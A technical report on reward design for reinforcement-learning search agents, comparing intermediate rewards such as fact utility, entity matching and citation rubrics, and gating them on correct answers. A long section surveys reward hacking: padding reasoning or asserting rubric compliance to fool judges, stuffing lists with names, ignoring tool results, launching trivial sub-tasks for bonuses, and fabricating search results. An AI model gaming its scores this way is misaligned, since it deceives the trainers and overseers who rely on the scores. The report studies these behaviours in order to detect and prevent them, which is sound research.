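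After a group of rollouts finishes, a program groups facts that have the same meaning. It compares their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and checks that negations, numbers and relations agree. It then estimates how useful each fact was from how often the rollouts that saved it answered correctly. If $N$ rollouts saved the fact and $S$ of them were correct, the utility is

$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar{R}$$

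where $\bar{R}$ is the group's success rate. The added constants keep a single lucky answer from giving a fact an extreme value. The potential of a fact store is $\tanh(\sum V)$, which adds up the utilities of its distinct facts and keeps the total between −1 and 1.

Suppose two of six rollouts answer the *Revenant* question correctly. Three rollouts, including both correct ones, saved the fact that DiCaprio starred in *Titanic*. That fact's utility is $2.5/4 - 1/3 \approx 0.29$. The third rollout, which answered incorrectly, also saved the name of the film's producer, a fact with a utility of $0.5/2 - 1/3 \approx -0.08$. If this rollout saved the two facts in that order, its potential rises from 0 to 0.28 and then falls to 0.21. The changes, +0.28 and −0.08, are its step rewards.

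FactAgent gives 80% of each reward to the step that saved the fact and 20% to the search that found it. It multiplies these shares by 0.5 and adds them to the outcome advantage. Because this happens after standardisation, GRPO doesn't cancel the weight, whereas it does cancel E-GRPO's.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* describes this as potential-based shaping "ensuring policy invariance", but the shaping doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The potential doesn't return to zero when the agent answers, so the near-miss above keeps a total of 0.21. The potential also depends on the outcomes of the current policy's rollouts, including the one it scores. Bahrpeyma concludes that when a potential depends on the learner in this way, the invariance guarantee doesn't carry over to the original task.

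Even if the potential were fixed and ended at zero, FactAgent would still give an advantage to actions that raise it immediately, because it credits each step only with that step's own change in potential. In the theorem's setting, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so the later potentials cancel and every action available in a given state loses the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The paper's proof about optimal policies concerns replacing the full history with the fact store, and assumes that the store retains everything relevant. The proof doesn't cover the added reward.

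The utility formula also behaves oddly when all the answers agree. In an all-wrong group, $S$ and $\bar{R}$ are both zero, so every fact has a positive utility of $0.5/(N+1)$, whether or not it is relevant. A fact that only one rollout saved gets 0.25, while one that all six saved gets 0.07. The agent therefore earns the most for saving facts that no other rollout saved. In an all-correct group the signs reverse, and saving any fact lowers the reward. Replacing the constant 0.5 with the group's success rate would make the utility zero in both cases. (These calculations treat answers as right or wrong, as the formula does, although the experiments used word-level F1 as the outcome reward.)

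FactAgent nevertheless did well in tests on seven ordinary question-answering sets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 51.2% exact match, ahead of 48.0% for the strongest earlier agent in the comparison, ReSearch. With 3 billion parameters, the margin was 45.4% to 44.3%. Removing parts of the method from the larger model lowered the average:

| Version | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
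| Full method | 51.2 |
| Facts grouped only if their wording is identical | 48.9 |
| No share of the reward for searches | 45.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 40.5 |

The 10.7-point difference between the first and last rows probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary search agent. FactAgent forgets anything it doesn't save, and an outcome reward teaches it to save facts only indirectly. Search-R1, which keeps its full history and trains on outcome rewards alone, scored 43.2% with the same base model, training questions and local document collection. ReSearch also trains on outcome rewards, but it had access to Google Search.

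The results also depend strongly on the weight, averaging 47.8% at 0.3, 51.2% at 0.5 and 45.2% at 0.7. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the peak at 0.5 is due to chance.

In the same tests, E-GRPO averaged 45.8%. The comparison may be unfair to E-GRPO because the training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which don't include the lists of hidden names it was designed to use.

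The agent learned to save more of the relevant facts. On HotpotQA, the share of reference facts in its store rose by nearly 40% in relative terms during training, while the agent trained only on outcomes showed no clear improvement. This measure doesn't penalise irrelevant facts, so saving more of everything would also raise it. But the average number of steps fell from about 4.3 to 3.2 during training, so the agent wasn't prolonging its searches to collect more facts.

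## How agents exploit intermediate scores

The reward formulas show how an agent could get a higher reward without answering better, but trained agents don't necessarily learn to do this. Researchers have reported a few cases in search agents, usually in a sentence or two about early experiments. The better-measured cases come from other kinds of models, so they show only what could go wrong in search training.

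### Reasoning that fools a judge

The most direct case in a search agent comes from early experiments with E-GRPO, in which Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether the agent's thoughts mentioned the listed entities. The agent learned to pad its thoughts with relevant-sounding phrases that didn't contain the entities, and the judge still gave it credit. On the polar question, the agent might write about "the expedition's celebrated vessel" and "its leader's great scientific program" without naming either.

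They adopted exact string matching instead, which gives such phrases no credit. They don't report how often the padding worked or how it affected accuracy, so the size of the problem is unknown.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) measured a similar trick in models that answer science questions without searching. A judge scored each response against a rubric. One model had started by imitating responses that a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubric. During reinforcement learning, this model increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without providing the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses. The same judge then regraded those responses under instructions not to credit such claims alone, and the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

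A second model had started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on responses the student wrote. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889, so the starting point seems to matter a lot. The judge could also resist the trick once its instructions described it. A better prompt might therefore have helped Zhao and colleagues too, although a trainer can only write that prompt after noticing the trick.

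Optimizing an agent's prompt can inflate a judge's scores without changing the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote the prompt of a defect-finding agent. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent open every explanation with a preamble full of them. The judge's scores rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

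### Longer lists and higher recall

Search agents have also learned to answer with too much text. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains agents against a simulated search engine, first used exact match as its reward for the final answer. The agent tended to write very long answers because these were more likely to contain the correct one. This could only work if the scoring accepted any answer containing the reference, since a strict comparison would reject the extra text. *ZeroSearch* switched to word-level F1. If the correct answer is James Cameron and an agent lists ten directors with two-word names, including him, its score is $2 \times 2/(20+2)$, or about 0.18.

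That reward was for the final answer, but an intermediate score based on recall has the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in models that critique two responses and pick the better one. Part of the reward measured how well the model's critiques matched a human's. At first this was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

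The researchers switched to F1, which lowers the score when a critique makes extra points. This worked for a while, but in longer runs the model began repeating identical critiques and its responses became very long. The critique score climbed while the reward for picking the better response fell. The researchers then had the judge that compares the critiques check for repetition first, but don't report how well this worked.

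Recall had looked like the best measure before training. With the strongest judge, recall agreed with the labels on 46 of 49 critiques, and F1 agreed on 42. But the model had written those critiques before it had any incentive to pad them. Similarly, the correlation between entity matches and correct answers may not hold once an agent trains on the reward, because Zhao and colleagues measured it on an agent that hadn't.

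Tao and colleagues add precision from the start in *WebLeaper*, whose questions can require dozens of entities. They present padding as a risk to prevent, not as something they observed. Let $R$ be the set of required entities and $O$ the set the agent collected. A function $s$ scores the similarity of two entities from 0 to 1, so that "USA" can count as "United States". The soft recall and soft precision are

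$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\max_{o \in O} s(o,r) \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\max_{r \in R} s(o,r)$$

and the reward combines them:

$$F = (1+\omega^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\omega^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary F1 score, and a larger $\omega$ gives more weight to recall.

Suppose a question has ten required entities. A careful agent collects six, all correct, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. Another agent lists 40 candidates and gets eight right, for a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8.

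| Reward | Careful agent | Agent listing 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F-score, ω = 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| F-score, ω = 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| F-score, ω = 4 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Including precision in the reward makes long lists score below shorter, more accurate ones, unless $\omega$, the weight on recall, is large. Tao and colleagues let trainers favor recall because the list of required entities may be incomplete.

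The formula could also reward the kind of repetition that Wang and colleagues saw under F1. Each collected name gets credit for its closest match, even if another name has already matched the same entity. Suppose the second agent adds 40 alternative spellings of names it is sure about, and the program counts each as a separate entity. Its precision rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its F-score at $\omega = 1$ from 0.32 to 0.69, although it has found no new entities. Merging different names for the same entity before scoring would prevent this.

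Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the agent's item F1 on WideSearch from 45.4% to 48.5% and its share of complete tables from 1.5% to 4.0%. No version was trained on recall alone, so it isn't clear whether the precision term contributed.

Rewarding precision can also discourage useful searching. When Han and colleagues replaced their recall reward with an F1-style score over retrieved documents, their agent searched less than half as often, making 1.23 searches per HotpotQA question instead of 3.05, and 1.49 per MuSiQue question instead of 3.48. The agent found fewer of the supporting documents and answered less accurately. Penalizing low precision makes more sense for names the agent chooses to report than for documents it can't see before searching.

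### Searches whose results go unused

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes valid tool calls and earns high rewards, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper's main example is DeepResearcher, a search agent trained on the format of its output and the correctness of its answer, so it wasn't exploiting a score for evidence. But a coverage reward may not prevent this behavior, because it gives credit for retrieving a passage whether or not the agent uses it.

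They noticed the problem partly from which tools the agent called. When they retrained DeepResearcher with a larger set of tools, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads whole pages. They track this during training with normalized entropy,

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. It is 1 if the agent uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. DeepResearcher's entropy fell over training. This is weak evidence of hacking on its own, since web search may simply be the most useful tool for these questions.

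In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it was searching for. They say this was typical, but they show only one simplified example and don't report how often it happened.

Proof-of-Use, a proposed remedy, numbers every passage the tools return. After each tool call, the agent must begin its next thought by stating whether the results were helpful and, if so, which passages it is using. A step earns +1 if the format is valid, the cited passages exist and the citations are consistent with whether the agent called the results helpful, and −1 otherwise.

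An agent could collect this reward by calling every result helpful and citing a passage at random, so a second reward measures whether the verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called a result helpful, a program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, recomputes the probability of that verdict, and rewards the agent by the size of the drop. An agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, while one that stays at 0.9 earns nothing. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards an increase in the probability of a "helpful" verdict.

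The third reward is for the answer. Early in training it depends mostly on whether the cited passages support the answer, and as the agent improves it depends more on whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three.

The Proof-of-Use agent averages 67.4% across seven question-answering sets when a judge model grades the answers, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. The gap is smaller by word-level F1, at 57.2% to 52.6%. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score on a set of biomedical questions only from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

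The Proof-of-Use agent first imitated examples from GPT-5, so the rewards alone don't account for these gains. But imitation can't explain most of the result, because an agent trained only on those examples averaged 41.9%. The bigger gap in the evidence is that Ma and colleagues don't measure how often either agent ignores its search results, so the higher accuracy suggests that the remedy works but doesn't show that tool-call hacking became rarer.

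An agent could also exploit the remedy by judging passages accurately but still answering from memory, because the second reward tests only the verdict. The check on whether the evidence supports the answer would miss this if the cited passages happened to support it.

Agents can also stop consulting their sources altogether. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained customer-support agents on an F1 score for their answers. In early runs the agents nearly stopped using the company's knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns, with more hallucinations. The remedy was a retrieval bonus of

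$$0.2\,p\,q$$

where $p$ is the precision of the answer and $q$ is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved. Because the bonus depends on both, collecting every section is worth little if the answer is full of unsupported claims. The agents retrieved more of the relevant sections and hallucinated somewhat less.

The total reward is capped at 1, which is one reason to keep the bonus small. An agent with perfect precision and retrieval already reaches the cap at an F1 of 0.8, so its answer can omit a third of the required claims without losing any reward. A larger bonus would let it omit more.

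### Easy sub-tasks for a bonus

An agent that chooses its own sub-tasks can raise its score by choosing easy ones. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can delegate sub-tasks to copies of themselves. They compared two bonuses in a crafting game, where the agent makes an item from ingredients that may also need crafting. One bonus was 0.4 for each sub-task a copy completed, and the other was 0.4 times the share of sub-tasks completed.

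With the first bonus, the agent launched many copies on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. The number of copies and the time per training step grew out of control, and the success rate dropped sharply after step 40. With the second bonus, training stayed stable for all 50 steps.

Under the first bonus, an agent that solves the task with two useful sub-tasks earns $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$, while one that fails after completing ten trivial sub-tasks earns 4. Under the second, the same agents earn 1.4 and 0.4. The second bonus gives an agent no reason to launch many sub-tasks, but it can still earn the full 0.4 by completing a single trivial one.

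Gandhi and colleagues also trained agents on multi-step web questions, but without a delegation bonus, so this behavior hasn't been shown in search. It couldn't occur in the same form with InfoFlow, which fixes its sub-goals before training. The risk is greater for a search agent that writes its own sub-questions and earns credit for answering them.

### Listing likely names

Entity stuffing means filling the agent's thoughts with likely names to raise the chance that some are on the hidden list. As of December 2026, no published report seems to show a search agent learning to do this.

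Severe stuffing is unlikely in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In their training curves, the average match rate stayed well below accuracy, whereas an agent that had mastered stuffing should have a match rate above its accuracy. Mild stuffing would be harder to rule out because they don't track how many names the agent writes. It can also look like ordinary planning, as when the agent in the successful polar rollout named two listed entities that it still had to confirm.

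Exact matching stops padding, since vague phrases don't contain the required name, but it doesn't stop stuffing, since it doesn't check how the agent arrived at a name or penalize wrong ones. The failed polar rollout, for example, would have earned credit for a medal the agent had only guessed.

Even poor guesses are likely to produce a match if the agent makes enough of them. If each name had an independent 5% chance of being on the list, twenty names would include at least one match 64% of the time. In a group where every answer is wrong, a single lucky match could then get strong reinforcement, like the stray mention of Switzerland in the earlier example.

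Several things may limit this. Many listed entities are too obscure to guess. E-GRPO gives every correct answer the full reward, so extra names add nothing to a successful rollout. And if every rollout in an all-wrong group writes the same list, their match rates are equal and the advantages fall to zero, so training stops encouraging the list but doesn't discourage it.

Models trained on other tasks have learned similar exploits. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe the emotions in a video, and scores the emotion words it lists against a reference. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words carried little penalty and increased the chance of a match. The model began listing many words, and *AffectGPT-RL* reduced the reward for long lists to counter this.

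*SPADER* looks for names in the search results instead of the agent's thoughts, so listing guesses in the thoughts would earn no reward. But the agent could put its guesses in its queries, since searching for a medal by name will usually return that name. *CoRe*, a system for rewriting video-search queries that is unrelated to the BrowseComp-Plus study of the same name, shows that a policy can learn something similar. Its rewriter added clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant. These longer queries received higher rewards because the relevance model slightly favored overlapping words. The scoring also cut each query at a fixed length, which hid how long the queries had become.

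Limiting searches reduces how much an agent gains by guessing through queries. Huang and colleagues run only the first query in each search call and stop after four turns. They chose the one-query rule to keep comparisons fair, but it also prevents an agent from raising its coverage by sending dozens of queries at once. Zhao and colleagues' looser limits would make this much easier.

A program that searches the whole transcript for names would also have to exclude anything the agent wrote itself. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an agent that wrote fake results for a query about who directed *Inception*, listing Christopher Nolan along with Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Nothing indicates that the agent was trying to match a list of names, though the output resembles entity stuffing. The paper attributes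 the fabrication to the critic, a second model that estimates rewards during training and couldn't distinguish the fake results from real ones.

### Warning signs during training

The usual sign of exploitation is an intermediate score that keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls. The total reward may not reveal the problem, because it can rise even when accuracy falls. Suppose an E-GRPO agent answers 40% of questions correctly, its wrong rollouts have an average normalized match rate of 0.3, and the match rate is weighted by 0.3. Its average reward is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.454$. If accuracy falls to 35% while the match rate among wrong rollouts rises to 0.8, the average reward rises to 0.506.

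*MemRetriever* (2026) found this pattern in a model that searches a store of long-term memories. The reward initially scored evidence by its textual similarity to the reference evidence, so passages could score highly without containing the key facts. The evidence reward kept rising, but question answering didn't improve to match. The revised reward counts only evidence that covers the required facts. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent's format score climbed steadily while its correctness fluctuated without a clear trend.

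Accuracy can also fall outright. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with a judge that scored each turn. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped without producing a final result. On all but one type of task, it did worse than an agent trained only on outcomes. Lowering the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. Zhao and colleagues saw no clear benefit from phasing out their entity bonus, perhaps because their agent hadn't begun to exploit it.

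Some problems appear only in long runs. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a model whose reward was still rising at step 1,302 while its accuracy fell, which showed only on held-out questions. Wang and colleagues saw repeated critiques only after they extended training. E-GRPO's runs were far shorter, so the lack of visible exploitation in them is weak evidence of what would happen over a thousand updates.

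An intermediate score can rise faster than accuracy even when the agent isn't exploiting it. Huang and colleagues' coverage-trained agent found more evidence but used it no better, so its coverage could rise faster than its accuracy. A trainer needs a second test to tell whether exploitation caused the gap.

Grading the same responses with a second judge can help detect exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, comparing the training judge with a stronger model from a different family. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores, since a training judge that is consistently too generous would only add a constant offset. The stronger judge can still make mistakes, and the same exploit could mislead both. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting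 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a public environment for testing such detectors.

Another option is to include a test that no honest agent can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* included one by accident, and when an agent passed it, this revealed that the agent was copying the expected answers. For entity rewards, a similar test could count how many names in the agent's output accidentally match the entity list for an unrelated question. If that count rose during training, the agent would be writing more names in general, relevant or not.

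Comparing correct and incorrect answers can also help show whether a model is exploiting a reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a bonus that looks easy to exploit, given for writing at least three lines of reasoning on a math problem. The trained model averaged 6.47 lines on correct answers and 5.51 on incorrect ones, and the share of lines containing arithmetic was 63% and 51%, respectively. Simple padding should have made the two groups look alike or reversed the difference, so the model probably wasn't just adding empty lines, although it could have exploited the bonus in a subtler way.

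Under E-GRPO, only wrong answers earn the entity bonus, so plotting the match rate separately for right and wrong rollouts can help detect stuffing. The first sign would probably be a rising match rate in wrong rollouts, along with longer lists of names and no increase in accuracy.

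## Rewarding intermediate steps only when the answer is correct

Gating gives an intermediate reward only if a condition holds, usually that the final answer is correct. Under that condition a wrong answer earns nothing, so the agent has little reason to pursue intermediate rewards instead of a correct answer. The reward then ranks correct rollouts by the quality of their searches, but near-misses and complete failures both earn 0.

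Gating therefore addresses lucky answers but not near-misses. The most detailed example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who object that outcome rewards give full credit for shortcuts. They call their intermediate score Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) and the training method that uses it Citation-aware Group Relative Policy Optimization (C-GRPO).

### Checking the clues behind a correct answer

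Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact statements, with a placeholder for each hidden entity. The *Revenant* question would become three statements: E1 won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*, E1 starred in the 1997 film E2, and E0 (the final answer) directed E2. These statements form the question's rubric, which stays fixed throughout training.

After a rollout, a judge model reads the agent's final response and looks for a name for each placeholder. A statement fails if any of its placeholders has no name. The judge checks the remaining statements against the pages the response cites, using only the parts the agent saw. A program then starts from the answer and moves between supported statements that share an entity. A statement counts only if the program can reach it, and the rubric score is the share of all statements that count.

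A response that names DiCaprio, *Titanic* and Cameron, with good citations, scores 3/3. Another response might answer "James Cameron" and prove that DiCaprio won the Oscar, but never name the film. The two statements about the film fail, and nothing connects DiCaprio to Cameron, so the score is 0.

The trainer doesn't need a list of the hidden entities, because the judge checks whatever names the agent supplies against the cited pages. An agent can therefore get credit for an entity that the question's builder didn't have in mind. At most 20 cited pages count, which stops an agent from citing every page it found. The trained agent cites only about four pages per answer, so the limit should rarely matter.

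### What the bonus changes within a group

Let $c_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be its rubric score. The reward is

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,c_i + \alpha\,c_i\,\frac{q_i}{\max_j q_j}$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.3$. A correct answer with half the best rubric score in its group receives a reward of $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, and a wrong answer receives 0 no matter how many clues it satisfies. Rollouts that break the format or exceed their limits also receive 0.

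GRPO's standardization makes the effect depend on how many answers in the group are correct.

| Correct answers in the group | Effect of the bonus on the advantages |
|---|---|
| None | No effect |
| One | No effect |
| Several, but not all | Ranks the correct answers, more strongly at higher weights |
| All | Ranks the correct answers, equally strongly at any positive weight |

If one rollout in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 whether its reward is 1 or 0.85, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The bonus therefore can't weaken the reinforcement of a lucky guess when that guess is the group's only success. If two of the four are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.85, their advantages are 1.15 and 0.83, compared with 1 each under an outcome reward, so training still reinforces the lucky guess, but less strongly.

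When every rollout in a group is correct, one that took a shortcut can get a large negative advantage. If seven of eight rollouts have the full rubric score and the eighth has half, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. InfoFlow's bonus can penalize an efficient search in the same way, but C-GRPO's penalty is easier to defend. The items missing from the shortcut are clues the user stated, so the agent had a reason to check them.

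### Evidence of shortcuts

One of Zhang and colleagues' training questions is about who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues form a chain from a charity that raises money for three health organizations, through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway, to the road. An agent trained with GRPO recognized the road and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" in its 21st round. It never identified the city, and guessed in its last thought that the city might be Ottawa. The agent trained with C-GRPO took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited sources for the rest of the chain.

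The shortcut took less work and gave the right answer, so it isn't obviously worse for the user. Zhang and colleagues argue that taking such shortcuts fails on harder questions. In one BrowseComp question, the agents had to find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with research for a novel. The GRPO agent didn't identify the spy, settled on the columnist David Ignatius and answered "American". The C-GRPO agent identified the spy, Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, and correctly answered "Australian".

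Even the successful agent was somewhat careless, citing an article that it had noticed didn't match the question. In the question, the spy's husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but in the article, an old acquaintance recognized him. A reward for supported clues can encourage agents to cite mismatched evidence like this if the judge accepts it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the 30-billion-parameter agents on BrowseComp questions that all of them solved. The rubrics had an average of 10.1 statements.

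| Agent | Pages cited | Statements with all entities named | Also supported | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| GRPO | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

C-GRPO trains directly on the metric in the last column, so its improvement there is unsurprising. The decline under GRPO is more informative because it suggests that outcome rewards made the agent slightly less thorough. But the differences are modest, and even the C-GRPO agent fully established only about half of the clues.

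Early in training, both agents learned to make fewer tool calls, which helped them stay within their limits. The GRPO agent's calls then rose slightly before falling again, while the C-GRPO agent's calls increased.

The rise matches the incentives. In the earlier stopping example, more searching was worthwhile if the chance of eventual success was above 20% under an outcome reward, or 44% under E-GRPO. Suppose that answering now, with a 20% chance of being right, would satisfy half the clues, while a later success would satisfy all of them. Under C-GRPO, answering now has an expected reward of $0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.17$, so the threshold falls to 17%.

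### The weight and the gate

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight and removed parts of the method with a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| α = 0 (GRPO) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
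| α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| α = 0.3, no check for named entities | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| α = 0.3, no connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| α = 0.3, no gate | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

A weight of 0.3 did best on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues think a larger weight distracts the agent from finding the answer, and Zhao and colleagues explained the drop at 0.5 in E-GRPO the same way. But each row comes from one trained model, and the scores are noisy. On BrowseComp, the standard error of a difference between two rows would be about 1.4 points if their results were independent.

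Removing the connection check lowered every score. Without the check, the agent learned to name entities that fit isolated statements but had nothing to do with the answer. This happened even though only correct answers earned the bonus, which shows that an agent can still game the bonus when its answer is right.

Removing the gate hurt performance the most, leaving the agent worse on all four benchmarks than before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wrong rollouts that received positive advantages when a group had few correct answers or many overlong ones. Such groups were common early in training.

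CaRR may also be especially unsuitable for rewarding wrong answers, because it gives credit for clues that connect to the agent's own answer, right or wrong. On the polar question, a response that wrongly names Julius von Payer could cite his role in the expedition, his ship and his medal, and get credit for all three. Training would then reinforce persuasive arguments for a wrong answer. E-GRPO doesn't require the entities to support the answer, and Zhao and colleagues' agents improved even though they got credit for wrong answers. The ablation is therefore strong evidence against an ungated CaRR score, but weaker evidence against rewarding near-misses in general.

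The judge seems fairly accurate. In a manual review of ten rollouts, it correctly judged 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. But those rollouts came from a model that hadn't yet trained on the reward, so training had not yet favored outputs that mislead the judge.

### A format reward that paid for wrong answers

*QuarkMedSearch*, the medical search agent whose format score climbed while its correctness fluctuated, provides a more direct test of gating. The reward in that run included a small bonus for following the output format, whether or not the answer was correct. Because even a wrong answer in the right format earned this bonus, the agent learned to force out an answer before it ran out of room.

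The revised reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer and the format are both correct} \\ 0.8 & \text{if only the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With this rule, correctness rose steadily and the format score improved alongside it. The evidence compares two sets of training curves, so it doesn't show how much the agents would differ on a benchmark. But it comes from the kind of agent this report covers, and the pattern is what we would expect from the incentives. The format was easier to learn than searching, and even a small reward for it stalled progress on the answer.

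The gate removes partial credit for wrong answers, but an agent about to reach its length limit still loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer and an unfinished rollout both receive a reward of 0.

### Rewarding well-chosen searches

Other researchers have rewarded good tool use only when the answer is correct. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to search only when they need to. It identifies two kinds of mistakes. In over-searching, the agent looks up something it already knows. To detect this, a program gives the search query to the model as a plain question and checks whether it reaches the same conclusion without searching. In under-searching, the agent relies on memory and gets a fact or an inference wrong. Another model checks for these errors.

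If $A$ and $F$ are 1 for a correct answer and a correct format and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the share of steps without either mistake, the reward is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4AFs$$

A correct answer in the right format with three good steps out of four earns 1.3. A wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.2, because the format reward, unlike the bonus for good steps, doesn't require a correct answer. This format reward resembles the one that caused trouble in *QuarkMedSearch*, but HiPRAG's agents make only about two searches per question and rarely have to choose between guessing and running out of room. Raising the format weight to 0.4 or 0.6 still lowered their accuracy.

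With a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven question-answering sets from 61.2% to 67.2%, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. The share of unnecessary searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. The 5.2% is a fairer baseline than the figure of more than 27% from earlier work cited in the abstract, because the agent that scored 5.2% differed only in the bonus. Accuracy also rose in the other five combinations of model and algorithm, so the gain is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

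Wu and colleagues then tested the two parts of the bonus separately. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that doesn't standardize rewards within groups.

| Steps counted in the bonus | Accuracy (%) | Unnecessary searches (%) | Errors in steps without a search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
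| Steps without a search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Rewarding the agent only for avoiding unnecessary searches made it too reluctant to search, even though the reward required a correct answer. Accuracy also varied with the weight, from 59.6% at 0.2 to 64.1% at 0.4 and 62.5% at 0.6.

A gated bonus can make a model less accurate than outcome rewards alone would if it ranks correct answers badly. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to find details in large images by cropping and zooming. A judge scores each correct rollout by comparing it with a record of how a person searched the same image, and that score is the reward. Wrong answers earn 0. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 44.3%, from 34.0% with outcome rewards. When the researchers paired each rollout with the record for a different image, accuracy fell to 28.6%,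 even though wrong answers still earned 0.

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge which of two long responses is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and, only when the verdict is correct, up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools. Without the tool reward, the model stopped searching and judged from memory. Rewarding suitable tool calls even when the verdict was wrong made it search excessively, in both training and testing.

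Hu and colleagues describe the over-searching but don't measure it. The gate may not have been the only difference, since the ungated reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, which implies a penalty for bad tool choices. The task also suits gating unusually well because a model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so all five rollouts in a group would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

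### No signal when every answer is wrong

Gating gives no signal when every rollout in a group is wrong, even if one of them found everything except the last fact. Partial credit was meant to provide a signal in such cases. STAMP's credit, which rescales the outcome advantage without changing its sign, has the same limitation as gating.

The bonus has no effect in groups with one correct answer or none. By the earlier estimate, about 63% of the groups of eight from Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent would have no correct answer on BrowseComp, and another 30% would have exactly one. A C-GRPO bonus could therefore affect only the remaining 7%, or somewhat more because failures cluster. By the same calculation, it could affect 96% of groups for an agent that succeeds half the time.

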